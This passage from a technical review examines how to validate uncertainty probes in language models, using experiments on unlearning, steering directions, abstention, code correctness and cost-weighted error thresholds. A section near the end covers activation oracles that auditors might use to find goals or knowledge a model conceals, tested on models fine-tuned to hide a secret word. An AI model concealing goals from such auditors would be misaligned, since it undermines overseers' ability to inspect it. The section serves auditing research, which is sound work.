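If a probe measures uncertainty, its score should fall when the model is given the answer. In the experiment described earlier, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions. The probe's score and the entropy both fell, and the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%.

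The test depends less on the choice of label than AUROC does. Accuracy and consistency improved together, so the probe's score should fall whether uncertainty is defined by error or by inconsistency. This also means the result can't show which of the two the probe tracks.

Besides adding to the model's knowledge, the passage made the prompt longer and let the model copy its answer instead of recalling it. The probe read the hidden state near the end of the answer, so it could have detected copying. The irrelevant passage suggested earlier would control only for length. A passage with a false answer in place of the true one would be more revealing, because the model would probably copy it just as consistently. A probe that tracks consistency should then give a low score, and one that tracks truth should not.

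The averages also don't show what happened on individual questions. About one answer in five was still wrong with the passage present. The evidence would be stronger if the probe's score fell most on the questions where entropy fell most, and stayed high where the passage didn't help.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* ran the opposite experiment, taking knowledge away from three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters in two ways. One was the unlearning mentioned earlier, in which further training makes the right answers to easy science questions less likely. The other was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention layers. The researchers trained accuracy probes on the weakened models, then tested them on the original models with the hard benchmarks GPQA and MMLU-Pro. If artificial uncertainty looks like real uncertainty inside the model, the probes should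 still work.

Probes trained with dropout had better Brier scores than ordinary probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, and probes trained with unlearning did in 10. The new probes were much better calibrated, but they were often worse at ranking answers, with AUROC falling in 6 of the 12 comparisons for dropout and in 8 for unlearning.

Most of the gain could come simply from lower probe scores overall. On GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B got 24.7% of the answers right. Dropout improved the Brier score of a probe reading the end of the question from 0.719 to 0.267. A constant forecast of 24.7% would have done better, scoring 0.247 × 0.753, or 0.186. The original probe was severely overconfident and the one with dropout less so, but neither was good at identifying wrong answers (AUROC 0.55 and 0.59).

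In the unlearning experiment, a probe could also predict errors by recognizing science questions. Half of its training questions came from SciQ, the science dataset that the model had been made to unlearn, and half from CommonsenseQA, which the researchers left alone, so errors should be concentrated in SciQ. The hard test questions were about science too, so this probe would assign lower confidence to all of them. This can't be the full explanation, because the probes trained with unlearning stayed well calibrated on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions that the original models nearly always got right.

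Unlearning a random half of a single dataset would remove the shortcut. The two halves would have the same topics and style, so a classifier given only the text could not tell them apart. Unlearning would also avoid the main weakness of added passages, since the prompts would not change. However, forgetting tends to spread to similar questions, and the probe might detect damage from the unlearning instead of uncertainty.

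The researchers also trained probes to recognize ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. The probes improved the Brier score in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but their AUROC was below 0.5 in three cases. This suggests that the probes respond to the kind of uncertainty in their training data, so success at detecting artificial ignorance is weak evidence that a probe can detect ambiguity.

### Pushing on the direction

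A probe can predict a label from information that the model never uses. Steering the model along the probe's direction, or a similar one, tests whether the model uses the information the probe relies on.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, applied this idea to abstention. They first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. For GPT-4o, confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia passages matched it, or features of its wording and topic.

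They also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence still predicted which questions it would skip. But it did not apply the threshold literally. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

For the direct intervention, they used Gemma 3 27B because they could edit its hidden states. They chose 50 questions the model had answered correctly, 25 with a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, and 25 with a small gap. They took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a direction and steered the model along it on 500 other questions. The abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the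 strongest push toward high confidence.

This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence. The researchers chose their 50 questions partly by how close the model came to abstaining. A direction that represented only "about to choose option 5" would also separate the two groups and change how often the model abstained.

Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity, and attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability between abstaining and the best answer. This doesn't settle the matter, because the intermediate quantity is close to being the outcome itself. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining had the highest probability.

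They reason that a direction should come from the setting where researchers apply it, as is common practice in steering. For this question, it would be more informative to take the direction from the first round, where abstaining was impossible, because that direction could not merely signal option 5. If it still changed abstention in the second round, the case that it represents confidence would be much stronger.

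Kumaran's separate study of reported confidence came closer to this. It derived a direction in Gemma 4 from stated confidence and removed the part shared with token probabilities. Pushing the model toward low confidence made it abstain more often than normal, while pushing it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already rarely abstained.

Kazei found a direction that controls behavior without representing uncertainty. In Qwen3-1.7B, a strong push along the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers made 97% of 30 wrong answers open with typical refusal words, mostly "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% became actual refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its hidden states, produced refusals at about the same rate. The direction seems to select an opening phrase, after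 which the model generates text as usual.

Two other directions, 50 to 81 degrees from the first and from each other, had the same effect. A successful push therefore doesn't identify a unique uncertainty direction, since quite different directions can lead to the same first word. An unsuccessful push is also inconclusive. When Kazei refitted the probe to the hidden states at an earlier processing step, the new probe separated the two classes equally well but had only half the effect on the output.

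The usual control is a random direction of the same size. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), the direction under study systematically changed abstention, while random directions did not. Kazei found a less clear difference in Gemma 2 2B. A moderate push along the refusal direction turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for random directions. A push three times as strong turned 40% into refusals, compared with up to 20% for random directions. Random controls show that the effect is more than general disruption, but they can't distinguish a direction for uncertainty from one for a habit of opening with "As", because a random direction will almost never match either.

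Deriving the direction from a different source of uncertainty is a better control. *TRAPSBench* (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about video. Directions computed from badly posed questions about intact video also controlled abstention when the visual evidence was missing, and the reverse held. The two kinds of direction had a cosine of only 0.25, so they were related but far from identical. The transfer between the two cases makes it unlikely that the directions encode a peculiarity of one kind of question, although both could still be directions for abstaining, whatever the reason.

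### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had to validate measures of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as openness to experience. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two requirements for such measures. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of different traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both requirements to benchmarks, on the grounds that a model's capabilities can't be measured directly either.

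In Campbell and Fiske's procedure, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which uses the procedure to check ergonomic assessments, lists the criteria. Two measures of the same trait should have a correlation well above zero. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits, even those measured by the same method.

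For example, a researcher applying this to probes might use question difficulty as the second trait. One probe would predict the model's uncertainty and another would predict difficulty. The researcher would also measure both traits from behavior: uncertainty by how much the model's sampled answers vary, and difficulty by how often other models get the question wrong.

| Pair of measures | Relation | Correlation |
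|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty probe and variation in answers | Same trait, different methods | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty probe and other models' errors | Different traits, different methods | 0.45 |
| Uncertainty probe and difficulty probe | Different traits, same method | 0.70 |

The 0.50 is evidence of convergent validity, but the other rows show that the probe lacks discriminant validity. It follows difficulty almost as closely as it follows the variation in answers, and it resembles the difficulty probe more than either. A paper that reported only the 0.50 would seem to have validated its probe.

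Real results can fail in this way. In *Confidence Without Cause*, a probe trained on correctness predicted reliance on physics shortcuts with an AUROC of 0.77, about the same as a probe trained to predict that reliance. The researchers link this to an overlap between shortcut problems and hard problems. The second probe's score therefore doesn't show that it learned anything specific to shortcuts.

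For uncertainty, the most useful version of the test is to train a probe on one label and score it on the others. A text classifier has to be trained and scored on the same labels for comparison. Without that comparison, a probe could succeed by using a shortcut, because one cue often predicts several labels. For example, yes-or-no questions tend to have low entropy and are also easier to get right by guessing, so a probe that only detected this type of question would appear to transfer from entropy to correctness. If the probe beats the text classifier on labels that neither was trained on, the hidden states contain information, beyond the text, that the labels share.

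Kossen and colleagues ran half of this test by scoring entropy probes on correctness, but they didn't include a text classifier trained on entropy. Kumaran and colleagues' abstention study had the controls but used confidence measures instead of transferred probes. Stated confidence and the probability of the chosen answer correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for the other and for difficulty, topic and wording. This is decent evidence that both measures reflect something the models act on, but it isn't evidence about truth, since stated confidence was worse than answer probability at identifying right answers.

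A probe may show weak convergence because the labels themselves agree weakly with one another. If sampling agreement and stated confidence have a correlation of 0.1 across a set of questions, a probe that reproduced sampling agreement perfectly would also have a correlation of 0.1 with stated confidence. Researchers should therefore report how well the labels agree with one another before they judge a probe by its agreement with all of them. They should also compute the labels from separate samples. Entropy and empirical accuracy computed from the same ten answers share sampling error, which can make the two labels look more closely related than they are.

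The same reasoning can make interventions more informative. Pushing a model toward low confidence should make its sampled answers more varied, lower its stated confidence and increase abstention, without changing unrelated features such as the answer's language or format. A direction that only makes the model begin its answer with "As" might increase abstention, but there is little reason to expect it to produce the whole pattern.

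## Which label fits which use

A probe that passes every test in the last section still needs a target to be scored against in practical use. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 scored their detectors against correctness. Eleven scored them on whether the answer rests on a supplied text, six on whether two of the model's own signals agree, and three on whether the question is answerable and clear. These groups overlap because some papers used more than one target. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions and hold that it has no ground truth, so researchers have to pick a target, and they disagree about how.

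### Three positions

Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should score detectors against the correctness of a model's answers. They reason that people attach a detector to a deployed model to keep false answers from users, which works only if the detector gives false answers higher uncertainty scores than true ones. They add that models often repeat false answers consistently, so a measure of consistency can miss them.

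The objection that uncertainty concerns the model's belief is stronger here than Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their reply, described earlier, concedes that measuring belief is useful in research, so their argument applies only to deployment. They respond better to the objection that open-ended requests have no right answer. They point out that a doctor can word a treatment plan in many ways, but the prescribed dose is either safe or toxic.

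The case for judging a detector by a property of the model starts from what its score is supposed to measure. An uncertainty score describes the model, while correctness also depends on the world and on luck. A detector could therefore measure the model perfectly and still do badly against an answer key. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) gives a formal version of this view. It assumes that the model picks the answer with the highest expected utility under its own distribution $p_M$, and defines its confidence by that utility:

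$$\max_{y'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_M(\cdot\mid I)}\bigl[u(y',y)\bigr],$$

where $I$ is the instruction and $u(y',y)$ is the value of answering $y'$ if $y$ is right. If $u$ is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the Australia question gives 0.8, which is just sampling agreement. With half credit for naming the wrong Australian city, it gives 0.9.

A model has many such properties, and they conflict. In the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, confidence stated in one format ranked questions almost independently of confidence stated in another. A defender can name one measurable property, such as whether the model would give the same answer again. But someone has to choose that property, and even the formula above needs a utility, so the label already depends on a purpose.

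The remaining view is that the criterion should follow from the use. People act on scores, and each kind of action can go wrong in its own way, so the criterion should record that failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach when a model carries out a task in many steps, with evaluation covering both how likely the task is to fail and whether stepping in now would change the outcome. If a task will fail because a website is down, interrupting the agent gains little. In the paper's experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

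If the label depends on the detector's use, researchers can pick whichever use makes their detector look best, and a developer may later apply it to something else. Researchers can reduce both risks by fixing the use and the criterion before they see the results, and by testing again when the use changes. With that condition, this is the most convincing of the three views. Under it, detectors meant to protect readers should be validated against the correctness of the model's answers, and detectors meant for studying the model should be validated against a property of the model.

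### Abstaining or passing a question to a person

If a system abstains when it is unsure, its uncertainty detector should be validated against correctness, because the harm comes from wrong answers that reach the reader. In long answers, each name or date needs its own correctness label, and entity-level probes check these individually. AUROC does not show how many of the system's answers are wrong, so researchers report the error rate at a given coverage (the share of questions answered).

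*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two ways to choose which questions Qwen-7B answers on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark. One ranks questions by average log-probability, and the other has the model check its own answers. When the model answered the 80% of questions that looked safest, 36.9% of its answers were wrong with log-probability and 27.1% with self-checking. With errors limited to 10%, it could answer 0.9% of the questions using log-probability and 46.3% using self-checking.

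Phillips and colleagues made this kind of comparison for semantic entropy, a semantic entropy probe and an accuracy probe. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of the benchmarks TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA. Both probes read the last token before the answer. To combine two signals, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to their scores.

They drew a curve of error rate against coverage for each signal and measured the area between it and the curve for a perfect ranking. They also set target error rates from 5% to 30%, chose a threshold for each on separate questions, and measured how far the error rate on the test questions was from the target. Lower is better for both measures. The averages over the four models were:

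| Signal | Excess area, TriviaQA | Excess area, BioASQ | Excess area, MedicalQA | Distance from target, TriviaQA | Distance from target, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Semantic entropy and accuracy probe | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
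| Both probes | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The table leaves out the distance from target on MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of questions correctly. A system that found no safe threshold and abstained on every question received a penalty based on its error rate without abstention, although it had given no wrong answers.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining entropy with correctness generally helps. Their results support this well for the two probes, since adding the accuracy probe to the entropy probe improved every average in the table. This pair also needs no sampling. The evidence for adding the accuracy probe to sampled entropy is weaker, because the clear gains were on TriviaQA and AUROC fell in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so some of these differences are probably noise.

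The better single signal also depended on the model. On TriviaQA, sampled entropy had a higher AUROC than the accuracy probe for Llama (0.88 against 0.81) but a lower one for Qwen (0.84 against 0.89).

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a signal works at strict error limits. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, sampled entropy had a higher AUROC than the accuracy probe, 0.81 against 0.76. Yet the entropy-based signals could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the model answered almost no questions. Adding the accuracy probe lowered the error rate they could reach.

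Ties in entropy can produce such a floor. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers have zero entropy and 12 of those 60 are wrong. Even the strictest threshold accepts all 60, so the error rate among accepted answers cannot go below 20%. An accuracy probe can rank those 60 answers, so a developer who needs a low error rate should include correctness labels in training as well as in testing.

### Judging code

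Tests make correctness unusually clear for code, but a label can still describe either the program or the model's verdict on it. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then say whether each program was correct. One label recorded whether the program passed its tests, and the other whether the model's verdict was right. The labels differ when a model rejects a broken program, because the program fails its tests but the verdict is right.

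A developer deciding which programs to test needs the program label, while one deciding whether to rely on the model's review needs the verdict label. The verdicts are worth checking because their balanced accuracy, which weights working and broken programs equally, was only 57% to 74%.

Campos and colleagues trained probes on one programming language and tested them on another, using Python, C++ and Java. They also moved between LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call software libraries. The AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder-30B were:

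| Label | Signal | Same language | New language | From LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Probability of "Yes" | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Program | Probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Verdict | Probability of the verdict | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Verdict | Probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Verdict | Probe on six selected dimensions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The researchers selected the six dimensions by copying parts of the hidden state from one run to another and finding a part that changed the verdict. This selection made the verdict probe more robust across languages for Qwen3-Coder but did not significantly help for the other model, gpt-oss-20b. None of the verdict detectors transferred reliably between benchmarks.

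For program correctness, the model's own "Yes" probability is a strong choice in a new language, because it needs no labelled programs and its performance barely dropped. The probe was better in the language it was trained on, but for gpt-oss the probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.69 in a new language, level with the "Yes" probability.

Consistency was not a dependable alternative. Campos and colleagues used EigenScore, which measures how much hidden states vary across sampled programs, to predict whether at least half of the programs for a problem would pass. For Qwen3-Coder, EigenScore scored 0.50 on LiveCodeBench, where the average "Yes" probability scored 0.88. On BigCodeBench, EigenScore scored 0.66 and the "Yes" probability scored 0.67. EigenScore needs no training, so it can't overfit to the setting it was trained in, but that is little help when it predicts no better than chance, as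 on LiveCodeBench. It may do poorly because programs can look very different and still do the same thing. A measure that compared what the programs do might work better.

Much of what the detectors picked up was the difficulty of the problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, AUROC in a new language was between 0.58 and 0.64 for all methods and both models. These detectors are therefore suited to deciding which problems need testing, but they are weak at choosing among ten programs for one problem. Detectors meant for that choice should be judged by how well they rank programs within each problem.

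### Checking a model's words against its state

Suppose one model expresses certainty that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and gives that answer in all ten runs. Another expresses certainty that the capital is Canberra, but gives that answer in only four of ten. Only the first model's stated certainty matches its behavior, yet an answer key would fail that model and pass the second. Correctness therefore cannot be the criterion for whether stated certainty matches behavior.

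The comparison needs one label for what the words convey and another for the model's state. The second label has to come from something other than those words, such as sampling agreement, as in faithful calibration. Liang and colleagues note that this kind of check needs no reference answers.

The choice of probe matters when checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal uncertainty. A probe trained on stated confidence learns to predict what the model says, so comparing the two mostly measures how well the probe was trained. A probe trained on semantic entropy is a better stand-in for the internal state, provided it also works on the questions being tested. Correctness is still worth reporting separately, because a model that always confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital would mislead readers even though its stated confidence matches its internal state.

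### Reading one model through another

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in words. Auditors might use one to look for goals or knowledge that a model conceals. The right answer is then a fact about the audited model, so scoring against correctness is the same as scoring against a property of that model.

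Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this where they knew the answer. They used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever naming it, with 20 possible words. Four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, had to name the word from the hidden states. Each method of measuring confidence had 6,000 trials per oracle:

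| Confidence measure | ECE, lowest to highest of four oracles | AUROC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over 20 samples, temperature 1 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated number from 0 to 100 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Choice among the 20 words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

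The oracles' stated confidence numbers gave no useful signal. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong than when it was right. Scoring five confidence labels by their probabilities recovered some of the signal, so the oracles had information that was missing from their stated numbers.

For free-text answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement over twenty samples as the best-calibrated measure. Its worst result was better than the worst result of any other measure, but at the default temperature other measures had a lower ECE on three of the four oracles. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a better temperature for each oracle.

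Having the oracle score all 20 candidate words gave the best AUROC on every oracle and raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. When the oracle answered in free text, generic words such as "secret" took probability away from the right answer. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates, and usually no labelled examples for tuning. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that ranking matters more than calibration in that case, because the auditor will check the most confident answers by hand.

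### Putting a price on each kind of error

Even when correctness is the agreed criterion, which detector is better depends on how much harm its mistakes cause. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rules for balancing errors against the downside of declining to decide.

In the earlier invented example, 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong. A detector that flags every inconsistent answer catches 25 of the errors and raises 10 false alarms. Suppose an accuracy probe, at a fixed threshold, catches 36 errors and raises 24 false alarms. As yes-or-no detectors, the two have AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75. Suppose also that each false alarm wastes 1 unit of a reviewer's time, and that an error the reviewer catches counts as no loss.

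| Policy | Missed errors | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 5 | If a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag inconsistent answers | 15 | 10 | 25 | 85 | 310 |
| Flag with the accuracy probe | 4 | 24 | 28 | 44 | 104 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Flag nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 | 200 | 800 |

The inconsistency detector is the better choice when a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and the accuracy probe is better once a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad. Above 9 times, sending every answer to a reviewer is better than using either detector at these thresholds.

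A detector that gives calibrated probabilities can adapt to the prices. If a miss costs $M$, a false alarm costs $F$ and the chance of error is $p$, flagging an answer is cheaper when $pM>(1-p)F$, which means

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

The threshold is 50% when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 17% when a miss is 5 times as bad and about 5% when it is 20 times as bad. These thresholds only work if the detector's probabilities are accurate. If a detector halved every probability, an answer with a 20% chance of error would appear to have a 10% chance and fall below the 17% threshold.

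Chen and colleagues propose limiting false alarms to under 0.1% of right answers and counting how many errors a detector still catches. That suits a service whose users will switch off a warning that interrupts them too often. The limit would rule out both detectors in the table, even though, at all three prices, using either one costs less than using no detector. Where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as it might with drug doses, developers should instead limit the share of errors the detector misses and then count the false alarms.
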